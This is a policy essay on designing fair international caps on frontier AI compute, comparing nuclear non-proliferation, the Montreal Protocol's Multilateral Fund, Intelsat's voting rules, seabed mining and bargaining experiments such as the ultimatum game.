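India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Governments that exported nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which later refused to sell to any country outside the five recognized nuclear-weapon states unless it accepted inspections of all its nuclear sites. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group exempted India from this rule. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors, kept the rest for whatever use it chose, and repeated its promise not to test again.

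Supporters of the exemption said that India had a good record of not passing on its technology, and that inspecting 14 reactors was better than inspecting hardly any. But the exemption gave India the civilian trade for which other countries had renounced the bomb. It would also do badly on Franck's test of coherence, because the suppliers granted it to India by name and published no conditions that Pakistan, which wanted the same exemption, could try to meet. No member left the NPT over it, but after 34 years India, which had stayed out of the treaty and built weapons, was better off than a rule against doing so would suggest.

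### The holders' promise in 2026

The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to a little over 12,000, mostly through deals between Washington and Moscow. The last of those deals, New START, expired in February 2026. That left no binding limits on strategic arsenals for the first time since 1972, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), and the global stockpile is likely to grow.

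States without nuclear weapons once had a way to press for disarmament. The NPT's first term was 25 years, and in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a further fixed period, according to MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*. They extended it indefinitely, in return for a list of disarmament goals, stronger reviews every five years and a call for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The 2015 review failed over a dispute about a conference on that zone, and the 2022 review failed over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant.

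The 2026 review, in April and May, also failed. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the main cause was a dispute over a sentence stating that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence and Iran refused it, so the failure was not simply a revolt by the non-holders. But Flatoff and Kimball also report that the five holders, who had spent the conference accusing one another, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The deleted ideas included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean keeping the weapons indefinitely. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the holders were wrong to assume that others would keep their side of the bargain while the holders neglected their own.

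Many countries without nuclear weapons had already written a treaty in 2017 that bans them for everyone. It has 75 parties and 26 further signatories. All nine nuclear powers have stayed out, as have NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American weapons for protection (Democracy Now!, *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty*, 2026). The treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 by rejecting "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" (*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). The Arms Control Association, a sympathetic group, told the delegates that their treaty had not put enough pressure on the nuclear powers (*Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit*, 2026).

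These countries have protested, but they have not left the NPT or built a rival bloc. They have little reason to leave, because most do not want a bomb and leaving would free their neighbours to build one. A country excluded under a compute cap would give up more. A government that renounces nuclear weapons can still run nuclear power stations, but one that renounces frontier training gives up a large and growing civilian industry.

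### Belfield's treaty for chips

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, adapts the nuclear model in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and inspect data centres. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the agency had not certified.

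Belfield would introduce this in four phases. First, the members would set up a register of advanced chips, which would need reports from only six companies. They would then record who is responsible for each chip as it changes hands and audit a random sample. In the third phase, new chips would carry security features, such as one that checks whether a chip is where its owner claims by timing its response to a signal. Finally, the members would withhold chips from states outside the agency. A ban would have an effect quickly because a country cannot rely on a stockpile of ageing chips for long.

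The scheme improves on the NPT in two ways. First, a state qualifies by meeting the standards, regardless of what it had built by a certain date, and can regain its certificate if it loses it. Second, the safeguards also apply to the countries that make and own most of the chips, whereas the NPT requires inspections only for states without nuclear weapons.

Belfield raises three objections to his own proposal. A ban gives excluded states a reason to smuggle chips, make their own or find methods that need fewer. It could also look like the NPT's unfair divide, a criticism he takes from the scholar Kjølv Egeland. Rich importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it. Finally, it could antagonise China, which he expects to be outside the agency at first. He replies to all three that American export controls already cause most of these problems, while his agreement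 at least offers a way out of them.

That answer is a good defense of the treaty against the controls, but it doesn't compare the treaty with a fairer one. It is also dated, because he judged smuggling to be small and insignificant in 2024, which is hard to maintain given Epoch AI's later estimate for China. The larger difficulty is who writes the standards. The ban would need only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to take part, so every other country would apply for a certificate on terms that those five chip-supplying governments could change. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs together. Under both proposals, certified outsiders could buy chips while only the allies worked at the frontier, and none of the four phases obliges the allies to narrow the gap.

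A treaty can keep the number of holders small without favouring the present ones. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several proposals under which only a joint international laboratory could train systems above a set threshold. The treaty it proposes would apply one threshold to every country and let a network of national safety institutes pause any project above it.

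### What the privileged have had to deliver

Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the strongest navies made the first cuts, scrapping ships within a few years while Japanese observers watched. The United States gave up the most. The nuclear-armed states in the NPT promised only to negotiate disarmament, and states without nuclear weapons have argued for half a century about whether they have done so. Frontier states that want others to accept a lower limit would do better to follow the naval example. They could, for instance, declare and switch off a stated number of chips, or hold their own training runs to the common ceiling from the first day, with foreign inspectors present.

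Short of paying poorer states to accept a ban, access to peaceful uses is the most valuable thing holders can offer. It is one of Iran's reasons for staying in the NPT. But the technology that India and North Korea obtained for peaceful purposes also helped them build bombs. The problem is worse for chips, because the same chips can serve a hospital or train a forbidden model, whereas inspectors can measure how far uranium is enriched, and most power stations need only 3 to 5 per cent. Access to chips would have to come through inspected sites or remote services, and suppliers could cut it off, as they did to Iran and India with nuclear fuel.

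Whether to set a time limit is a harder choice. The naval treaty had one, and Japan used it to leave lawfully at the first opportunity. The NPT's members made their treaty permanent in 1995 and lost much of their power to demand disarmament. A compute cap could avoid part of this dilemma by setting an end date for the privilege but not for the ceiling. In the MIRI draft, for example, the American and Chinese vetoes on the Executive Council could lapse after ten years unless the other members voted to renew them, while the ban on the largest training runs continued. The two powers might well refuse, but they would then have to explain why a privilege they defend as a safety measure should continue after the reasons for it are gone.

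## Compensation and joint ownership in place of equal shares

Instead of a larger share of compute, negotiators can offer a country money, the use of what others build, or part-ownership of it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that renounced nuclear weapons similarly got access to peaceful nuclear technology, though suppliers could cut it off.

Compensation has the advantage that governments need not agree on what share would have been fair. Each only has to prefer the package to staying out. Suppose a country could earn $10 billion a year by building its own frontier AI systems and $2 billion by using foreign ones. A payment of $8 billion a year would leave it no worse off for giving up the right to build. By this calculation, as under Posner and Weisbach's condition, a country that could never have built such systems gets nothing. A part-owner of a joint venture, by contrast,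 gets part of whatever the venture earns, and usually a vote.

### The Montreal Protocol's three inducements

The most successful case of paying countries to accept a limit is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, reports that rich countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88 per cent of the CFCs. China and India used little, but by 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. Growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil threatened to double world output from its 1986 level.

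Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries that used less than 300 grams of ozone-depleting chemicals per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years.

It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. From 1990 members could not buy the chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not sell to them. Members also had to stop importing refrigerators, car air conditioners and similar goods that contained the chemicals. A non-member could escape the ban by showing that it met the protocol's limits, so countries were penalized for exceeding the limits rather than for failing to sign.

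Compensation came later, in June 1990, when governments meeting in London agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. If a refrigerator factory needs $2 million of new equipment and will save $500,000 by using it, the Fund covers up to $1.5 million. According to its own figures, the Fund began with $160 million for 1991–93. Donors promised up to $80 million more as other countries joined, mainly with China and India in mind.

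### Which inducement did the work

The 1987 text included the grace period, but China and India, the two countries that mattered most, still refused to sign, insisting that rich countries pay the whole extra cost. The Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2010) shows that China joined on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992. Each accepted the London Amendment, which contains the Fund, on the day it joined, so neither took on the duties without the money.

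The Fund does not explain why the others joined, since the same list shows that more than two dozen developing countries, including Mexico, Nigeria, Malaysia and Brazil, had done so before the London meeting. Some of them probably expected money to follow, because governments had been discussing a fund for about a year. But at that point the treaty's only inducements were the grace period and the threat to their trade.

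South Korea is the best evidence that the trade ban worked. It exported refrigerators and cars to countries that would soon have to refuse them, joined in February 1992, and did not rely on the Fund to pay for its conversion.

India's motives are harder to separate. Its government thought that rich countries had caused the problem and should solve it. It also feared depending on substitute chemicals that only foreign companies could make, a dependence some Indians called green imperialism. Two-thirds of the country's CFC users were small or informal businesses that officials hardly knew how to find. India joined seven weeks before the London Amendment took effect and about six months before members had to stop selling CFCs to non-members, so the timing fits either payments or the threat of sanctions as the motive. Pfluger concludes that payments were the main motive for both countries and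 that the threat of sanctions also mattered.

Scott Barrett, the economist who developed the test of self-enforcing treaties, stresses the trade ban, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Countries usually gain by staying out of a treaty, but the ban reversed this because each new member left outsiders with fewer countries to trade with. Under Barrett's stability conditions, the penalty for staying out rose with the number of members.

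The trade ban, softened by the grace period, was probably enough to bring in countries that imported the chemicals or exported goods containing them. China and India had their own factories and huge home markets, so they could have withstood the ban for some time, and it took money to persuade them to join. The payment was modest because substitutes existed. Factories could keep making refrigerators without CFCs, but a laboratory that gave up frontier training would have no equivalent product to turn to.

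The Fund's rule of paying only extra costs would also suit compute poorly, because it would pay countries to close or convert their data centres and AI companies and pay almost nothing to countries that had neither. China, which had the most factories, became the Fund's largest recipient. A compute fund for excluded countries would have to base payments on something else, such as population or need.

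### Votes and money under the protocol

In London, China and India gained a say in decisions as well as money. Seven developing countries and seven others run the Multilateral Fund, and a decision that goes to a vote needs a majority of each group. The amendment also changed the voting rule for speeding up the cuts. The 1987 rule required a two-thirds majority that included countries responsible for at least half of consumption, which in practice gave rich countries a veto. Since London, the two-thirds majority has had to include most of the developing countries and most of the others, so either group can block a decision.

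The amendment also protects poorer members by stating that their ability to meet their obligations will depend on whether the money and technology arrive. A country that cannot comply because they have not arrived can notify the secretariat, and the other members may not begin proceedings against it until they have met to consider the matter. This protection matters because it is unclear how anyone could make a donor pay. In a note for the *Virginia Environmental Law Journal*, Duval asked whether a country that withholds its contribution is even in breach of the protocol, and what developing countries could do to force payment.

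Donors have mostly paid, and the results have been excellent. The Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. In 2016 members also agreed to cut HFCs, which had replaced CFCs but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Almost all members have met their initial targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

The latest round of funding was less generous. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that an expert panel estimated the need for 2027–29 at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. In November 2026 governments settled on $695 million, nearly half of it left over from earlier years. IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* and the Ozone Secretariat give comparable figures for the previous two rounds.

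| Period | Total budget | New contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–23 | $540 million | $475 million |
| 2024–26 | $965 million | $526 million |
| 2027–29 | $695 million | $360 million |

New money thus fell by almost a third, partly because the Fund had not spent what it already held, which is a fair argument for giving it less. Still, even the best-run compensation scheme depends on donors who decide every three years how much to give, and developing countries now have far fewer CFC factories to bargain with than they had in 1990.

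### Ownership by use: Intelsat

The Fund pays poorer countries but does not make them owners. Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite body that protested against Tonga's claims, made them part-owners. A group of mostly Western governments founded it in 1964 to run a single worldwide system for telephone calls and television. An American company, Comsat, began with 61 per cent of the shares and managed the satellites. Other members resented this, and permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 spread control more widely.

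Under those agreements, each member's share of the investment was proportional to its share of the traffic, and Intelsat recalculated the shares every year. A country that used 3 per cent of the system owned about 3 per cent of it, and paid the costs and received the returns in the same proportion. Votes on the board of governors were also proportional to these shares, but no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the total, and the board divided any excess equally among the other governors. Small users could pool their shares to win a seat, and groups of at least five members from one region could sometimes get one even if they used the system very little.

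A compute body that copied these rules would be quite different from the two-member council in the MIRI draft. Suppose it had 27 governors, and votes were divided according to Epoch AI's estimates of where recent compute is located: 72 per cent in the United States, 10 per cent in China and 18 per cent elsewhere. The cap would cut the American vote to 40 per cent and give each of the other governors an extra 1.2 percentage points. China would have about 11 per cent, and the remaining 25 governors would together have about 49 per cent.

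Intelsat's board tried to reach unanimity. Failing that, a decision needed either two-thirds of the votes and at least four governors, or all the governors but three, whatever votes they held. The United States could block any decision under the two-thirds rule because everyone else together would have only 60 per cent of the votes, but 24 of the 27 governors could overrule it. Excluded countries would have a real voice, mostly because of the 40 per cent cap and the seats for small users. If votes had depended on use alone, those countries would have had only 18 per cent.

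Intelsat's members could also increase their shares. The American share fell to roughly a quarter by the 1980s as other countries made more calls. Intelsat charged the same price for the same service on every route, so revenue from the busy North Atlantic helped pay for routes with little traffic in Africa and the Pacific.

The United States accepted all this partly because it could not sell international calls without foreign partners, and each new member made the network more useful to it. A company that trains a frontier model needs no such partner, so excluded countries have a much weaker claim to a share of the business. American support for Intelsat's monopoly faded once American companies wanted to compete with it. Members had to consult before setting up rival systems that might do Intelsat serious economic harm, but in 1984 President Reagan declared that private competitors were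 in the national interest. Governments privatized Intelsat in 2001.

### The common heritage of mankind: the deep seabed

Governments tried joint ownership of the deep seabed on the opposite basis, giving every country an equal stake whether or not it could use the resource. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that the ocean floor beyond national waters, with its nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, should belong to everyone. Three years later the General Assembly declared it "the common heritage of mankind" with no votes against.

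The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea turned this into detailed rules in 1982. An International Seabed Authority would license mining and share the proceeds, taking particular account of developing countries' needs. It would also have its own mining company, the Enterprise. A company that wanted to mine would have to propose two sites of equal estimated value. The Authority would license one and keep the other for the Enterprise or a developing country, much as one child cuts the cake and the other chooses. Miners would have to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms, and rich states would lend it money for its first mine. Production limits would protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

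The Reagan administration rejected these terms, and Britain and West Germany also refused to sign the convention. The United States and several allies passed their own mining laws and agreed not to license overlapping sites, coming close to forming a rival bloc. By late 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect, but nearly all came from developing countries, which had neither the technology to mine nor the money to finance the Enterprise.

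In 1994 governments revised the regime before it took effect. The new agreement kept the phrase "common heritage" and the reserved sites but dropped the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and the duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine. It also divided the Authority's council into groups that could each block a decision, including one for the largest consumers of the metals and one for the largest investors, and guaranteed a seat to the country with the largest economy. Germany, Japan, France and Britain then joined. Negotiators had designed much of the revision for the United States, but it never ratified the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law.

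Poorer states accepted the revision because an equal share in a company with no ships and no capital paid nothing. Their large majority at the UN had won them good terms on paper, but only the states with the technology could make those terms worth anything. In return for their concessions, they got a treaty that bound most rich countries.

Their ownership has still brought them little. By 2025 the Authority had issued about thirty exploration contracts but had not finished its rules for commercial mining, so there were no profits to share. Some of the reserved sites have gone to companies sponsored by small Pacific states. Nauru's company, for instance, belongs to The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm that would take most of any profit. A compute body with equal ownership could easily have the same result, with excluded countries holding title to chips they lacked the money to buy or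 the engineers to run.

### What frontier states could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the fullest survey of compensation for AI. It defines benefit sharing as efforts to speed up international access to the economic and social benefits of AI, and describes three ways to do this.

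Frontier states can share the compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods that go into building AI. Governments could pool chips in a shared facility, as European states pool equipment for particle physics at CERN, or subsidise cloud computing for developers in poor countries. These resources let a country adapt systems to its own languages and problems, but each is of little use without the others. Using even good training data takes chips and engineers, and a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access.

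Frontier states can instead share access to finished systems, through applications, paid connections to a company's servers, or models that anyone can download. Sharing access costs them less than sharing chips, but users still face costs. At early 2025 prices, a month of moderate use of one leading model cost about $18, or 9 per cent of average monthly income in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Prices have been falling quickly, so affordability may matter less than the lack of power lines and phone masts.

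Or they can share money. Companies could promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, an idea called the Windfall Clause. Governments could tax AI companies and spend more on aid, or set up a global fund that owned shares in AI companies and paid out the dividends. Recipients can spend money on whatever they need most. But in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries met the UN's target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, which suggests that many would not keep a larger promise.

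Dennis and colleagues also sort the motives for sharing. One is to spread growth and better services to poorer countries, and another is to support technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop and regulate technology according to its own values. Frontier states may also share to win partners, open markets, or persuade others to accept safety rules. These motives can conflict, since a government that wants loyal partners may prefer them to depend on its systems, and countries seeking self-determination are trying to escape that dependence.

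They identify five problems that affect all the routes:

- Sharing may be redundant, if markets spread the benefits quickly anyway.
- It may be intractable, because it costs powerful governments and companies money and nobody can force them to pay.
- It may increase risk, by putting dangerous abilities in more hands or adding competitors to a race.
- Strategic rivalry may limit it, since states guard what they think gives them an advantage.
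- Frontier states may use it for coercion.

Sharing chips and methods can bring a lagging country close enough to the leaders to make racing worthwhile. Sharing money or finished services does this much less. So chips and methods, the compensation that best serves self-determination, are also the kind most likely to weaken the safety cap, unless the ceiling on single runs applies to the shared chips too.

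Coercion can be less obvious than cutting off a disobedient partner. A frontier state could restrict trade in a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to relax the restriction in exchange for concessions and call the result benefit sharing. It would be compensating other countries with something it had taken from them. A useful test for any offer is whether the country would have had the same thing under ordinary trade. Much of what a compute cap would offer excluded countries, such as the right to buy ordinary chips, fails this test.

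### One multinational frontier project

Governments could also pool frontier compute in a single project owned by many countries and ban frontier training everywhere else. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a version of this in 2023, called the Multinational AGI Consortium. In 2025, Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested Intelsat as a model for such a project.

A trained model is much easier to share than the chips that trained it, because many countries can use it at once if there are enough chips to run it. The scarce things would be seats, votes and outputs. Seats include jobs in the laboratory, where staff learn methods they can take home, and the right to host the site, which matters because the host government could seize it in a crisis. Votes would decide which training runs to start, when to stop them and who may use the resulting models. Outputs would include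 priority when many countries want to use a model at once, and perhaps the right to hold a copy.

Negotiators could give excluded countries substantial voting power without giving them anything dangerous. For example, starting a large run might require two-thirds of the votes, while a quarter would be enough to halt one. Countries with little compute would then have real power over the risk they bear, and using it would only make the project more cautious.

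Supporters of a joint project argue mainly that it would ease the race, in which a company or country that stops to test its system may lose its lead. If the joint project were the only legal one, it could stop without anyone lawfully overtaking it. Having one holder also avoids the added risk from several holders who could each cause a disaster. No single country would control the most powerful systems, provided that the votes and the site were well protected.

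Opponents reply that a system nobody knows how to control is equally dangerous whether an international project or a private developer runs it. If runs above the cap are safe, countries will reasonably ask why only the project may do them. If they aren't, the project's own runs endanger everyone, and exempting it defeats the purpose of the cap.

Pooling compute can create a danger that dividing it would have prevented. Suppose a dangerous run takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the world's yearly budget is 10^27. Five countries with equal shares would have 2 × 10^26 each, so none could do the run alone in a year, but a joint project with the whole budget could do it three times.

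This objection seems decisive against exempting the project merely because it is international. It is weaker against a project that obeys the same ceiling as everyone else and may raise it only when members agree on evidence that a larger run is safe. Such a project could do the permitted runs once instead of many times, share the results, and put the spare effort into safety research. It would also have less to distribute than an exempt project, so the excluded countries' stake would be worth less, at least at first.

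### Why a revocable promise is worth little

Every form of compensation has a timing problem. An excluded country gives up its chance to build frontier systems at the start, but the benefits arrive over decades. Before it signs, the other countries need its agreement and will offer a good deal. Once its engineers have left and its chips are out of date, they need its cooperation much less and have an incentive to give it less.

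Suppose access is worth $1 billion a year to a country for 20 years, so a reliable promise is worth $20 billion. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the provider ends access for good, the expected value falls to about $7.9 billion. Suppose too that the country closed its own AI programme in reliance on the promise and would have to spend $5 billion to rebuild it if access ended. The chance of a cut-off within the 20 years is 88 per cent, so the expected cost of rebuilding is $4.4 billion, which leaves the promise worth about $3.5 billion. A government that accepted it as though it were worth $20 billion would be making a very bad bargain. Dennis and colleagues likewise warn that withdrawal can leave a country more dependent on outside help than it was before.

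Cloud computing is especially easy to withdraw. Dennis and colleagues count it as an advantage that a provider can grant, adjust or end access as needed. This does help control misuse, but it is also the main drawback for a country deciding whether to sign away its rights.

The MIRI draft has this imbalance. In a post on countries that stay outside the agreement, MIRI's technical governance team offers members technical help and access to shared computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, with poorer states paying a smaller share of the costs. Outsiders would get no chips and would be banned from selling AI services to members. This closely resembles Montreal's mix of payment and trade ban. A member that withdraws must spend 12 months helping to disable its large clusters, and could face sanctions, cyberattack or the seizure of its hardware if it then races towards superintelligence.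 But the post describes no comparable consequence for a founder that stops providing compute.

### What could make the promise credible

The surest way to compensate excluded countries is to give them something that nobody can take back, such as money in their own accounts or copies of models on their own machines. Because a dangerous model could not be taken back either, frontier states could reasonably give away only models a generation or two behind the best, whose risks they have had time to study, and offer the newest ones as a service. Excluded countries would then still have the older models if the service stopped.

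Payment in advance can do the same for money. If donors put ten years of contributions at the start into a fund run by a committee like the Montreal Protocol's, with half its members from recipient countries, no later parliament could cut the money. Donors would dislike losing leverage over recipients who cheat, but they could keep some by letting the committee suspend payments to a country after an independent finding that it had broken the rules.

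During the Montreal Protocol's grace period, China and India kept their factories running while the money arrived, so donors had reason to go on paying. As a further safeguard, excluded countries could likewise keep engineers, universities and modest clusters well below the ceiling. This adds little safety risk, and a country that can still train and adapt smaller models will suffer less if the provider fails to deliver.

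Having more than one provider would also help. A country with contracts in both the United States and China could turn to one if the other cut it off, unless the two acted together. A joint council of the two powers would make this protection less reliable, because it could cut off both sources at once. Voting rules like Intelsat's, under which even the largest member could not act alone, would protect users better than a contract with either power.

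Treaties can also link the two sides' duties, as the London Amendment does. A compute treaty could release a country from its obligations if its access stops. That would give providers a strong reason to keep their word, but if a provider defaulted, the released country could exceed the ceiling on single training runs, putting everyone at greater risk. Negotiators could avoid this by keeping the ceiling binding even after a default. A default could instead release the country from lesser duties, such as its contributions to the inspection budget, and entitle it to payment from the advance fund and to part of the defaulting state's allowance of new chips.

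## How people and governments respond to unfair shares

A government can find an offer of money and access insulting even if accepting it would leave the country better off. If governments weigh only gains and losses, a modest payment should persuade any country that had no prospect of building frontier AI to join. The same payment could fail if governments refuse offers because they are unfair.

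In historical cases, it is rarely possible to separate resentment of an unfair share from self-interest. Japan resented the naval ratio, but it also wanted to dominate the western Pacific. Experimenters can separate the two motives by offering people an unfair deal that they would lose money by refusing.

### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with a stranger. If the stranger accepts, both get their shares; otherwise, both get nothing. The players are anonymous and normally meet only once, so refusing cannot win a better offer later. A stranger who cared only about money would accept a single cent, and a proposer who expected this would offer no more.

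People can refuse an unfair share even when accepting it would leave them better off. Experiments test this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. Proposers offered 40.4 per cent of the money on average, and responders refused 16.2 per cent of offers. *Social preferences across different populations* (2017) reports that most responders refuse offers of 20 per cent or less.

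The evidence is strongest for small sums. The median pot in the pooled studies was $10, and nearly two-thirds of the results came mainly from students of economics or business. Responders refused less often when the pot was larger, although proposers offered almost the same share. In north-east India, Steffen Andersen and colleagues raised the pot to about 1,600 hours' pay and found that almost nobody turned down a very unequal offer. A poor government offered a tenth of a very large gain might likewise accept it despite being angry.

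### How much inequality people will accept

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt gave the usual explanation in 1999. They proposed that people dislike unequal outcomes, particularly when they are the ones behind, which economists call inequity aversion. If you get x and the other player gets y, the deal is worth

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

where α measures how much you mind being behind and β how much you mind being ahead. Suppose a proposer offers you a share s of the pot, and s is less than half. You are behind by 1 − 2s, so accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s). Refusing leaves both of you with nothing and is worth zero. You should therefore accept only if s is at least α/(1 + 2α).

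Fehr and Schmidt chose a mix of people that matched earlier ultimatum games.

| α | Share of people | Smallest offer they accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | anything |
| 0.5 | 30% | 25% of the pot |
| 1 | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 10% | 44% |

With this mix, 40 per cent of people would refuse an offer of 30 per cent of the pot, but only 10 per cent would refuse an offer of 40 per cent. Proposers who know roughly how responders feel have good reason to offer about 40 per cent, even if they don't care about fairness.

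Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and put α at 0.467 and β at 0.331. Someone with that α would refuse any share below 24 per cent. But the estimates varied widely, and about 40 per cent of those for α were zero or negative, so many people apparently do not mind being behind.

In this formula the smallest acceptable share is the same whether the total is $10 or $10 billion, which doesn't fit the finding that people refuse less often when more is at stake. The formula also leaves out how the split came about. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003) let proposers choose between an eight-to-two split in their own favour and one alternative. When the alternative was an even split, 44 per cent of responders refused the eight-to-two offer. When the alternative was for the proposer to keep all ten points,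 9 per cent did.

If governments responded to a treaty offer in the same way, the sponsors of a compute cap could win acceptance for an unequal division by showing that no fairer one was safe. They could probably show this for a ban on very large training runs. It would be much harder to show for a permanent veto, since Intelsat's rules prevented its largest member from deciding anything alone.

Responders are also more tolerant of low offers when the proposer seems to have earned an advantage. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues (1994) gave the proposer's role to the winners of a quiz. Proposers offered less than when chance had assigned the roles, and responders did not refuse noticeably more often. Frontier states would surely argue that they had earned their lead, and excluded countries would answer that export controls had kept some of them from competing.

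Most excluded countries also differ from a responder in the ultimatum game because their refusal of a cap would barely hurt the countries that proposed it. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues (2009) tested a version of the game in which a responder who refused got nothing but the proposer still kept their share. Between 30 and 40 per cent of responders still turned down unfair offers, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in the ordinary game. So some people refuse out of pride or principle, but about half of the refusals seem to depend on being able to punish. This is reassuring for the sponsors of an unfair cap if they face small countries one at a time, but less so if those countries can act together or one of them could carry out a dangerous run.

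### Whether politicians behave like students

The political scientist Brad LeVeck and colleagues ran the ultimatum game with experienced policymakers, including former members of Congress and top cabinet officials, according to UC Merced. UC San Diego's *Seasoned Policymakers Drive the Fairest Bargain of All* reports that these players refused low offers more often than typical samples of the public, and that the most experienced refused most often. The policymakers also made fairer offers to one another, apparently because they expected low ones to be refused.

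Refusing low offers can make sense over a diplomat's career, because a diplomat who accepts one poor deal will be offered another. Diplomats may carry this habit into laboratory experiments that have no later rounds, so their refusals there may reflect long-term self-interest more than a dislike of unfairness. The difference hardly matters for a compute cap, since governments also bargain with the same partners for decades.

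*How Do Politicians Bargain?* describes an ultimatum game in which 1,100 sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Switzerland and the United States showed a strong bias towards their own party. If governments treat allies and rivals as these politicians treated colleagues and opponents, they would be more likely to accept the same share from an ally than from a rival.

### Unequal players and a common disaster

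In the ultimatum game, players divide a gain, whereas a safety cap would be meant to prevent a shared loss. Manfred Milinski and colleagues built a game for that situation in 2008. Six students each received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept what they had left; otherwise they faced a known risk of losing all of it.

Each player's equal share of the target was €20, which left €20 that the player was certain to keep if the group reached the target. A player who paid nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep €4 on average when the risk of loss was 90 per cent, €20 when it was 50 per cent and €36 when it was 10 per cent. Five of the ten groups reached the target at 90 per cent risk, one of ten did at 50 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent. Players responded to the size of the danger, but half the groups still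 failed at the highest risk, even though all players had started equal.

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, in *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), added inequality to the version with a 50 per cent risk. Contributions in the first three rounds were fixed in advance, and players chose freely after that. In the equal version, all six players had to pay €2 a round. In the unequal one, three players had to pay €4 a round and the other three paid nothing. The fund held €36 after three rounds either way, but in the unequal version the players who had paid nothing entered the fourth round much richer than the others.

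Paying €2 in each remaining round looks like equal treatment and would be just enough to reach the target. The table compares what a player would keep by doing this with the average result of paying nothing more in a group that missed the target.

| Player | Money after round 3 | Kept if all pay €2 a round | Average if the group gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal version | €34 | €20 | €17 |
| Unequal version, rich | €40 | €26 | €20 |
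| Unequal version, poor | €28 | €14 | €14 |

On average, a poor player gained nothing from these equal payments except certainty. For everyone to finish with €20, each rich player had to pay €20 over the last seven rounds and each poor player only €8.

Five of ten groups met the target in the equal version and two of ten in the unequal one. In further versions, players could twice make non-binding announcements of how much they meant to pay in later rounds. Seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal groups then met the target. The successful groups tended to remove the inequality as the game went on, with rich players signalling early that they would pay more.

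With only ten groups per version, the fall from five to two could easily be luck. The game also doesn't isolate the effect of unfairness, because the table suggests that the poor had little financial reason to go on. But it shows how identical obligations can give the poorer side no reason to cooperate, and how the richer side can fix this at little cost if it speaks first, as Hughes did at the Washington conference.

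The players also knew exactly what threshold would trigger the disaster. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, reports that cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain about the threshold, while uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did little harm. Nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous training run would take, so a government unhappy with its share could find an expert who thought the threshold was higher.

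In both of these games, people spent their own money. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, put 18 players into six "countries" of three and had them play three games of ten rounds. In one version, each country elected a representative to make its decisions and could replace them between games. Voters tended to choose selfish representatives, who paid less than their share, and fairer representatives largely made up the difference. Everybody gained from avoiding the disaster, and the selfish countries gained most. A government may therefore hold out for a better share because its voters reward toughness, even if none of them feels wronged.

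### What voters say about sharing the burden

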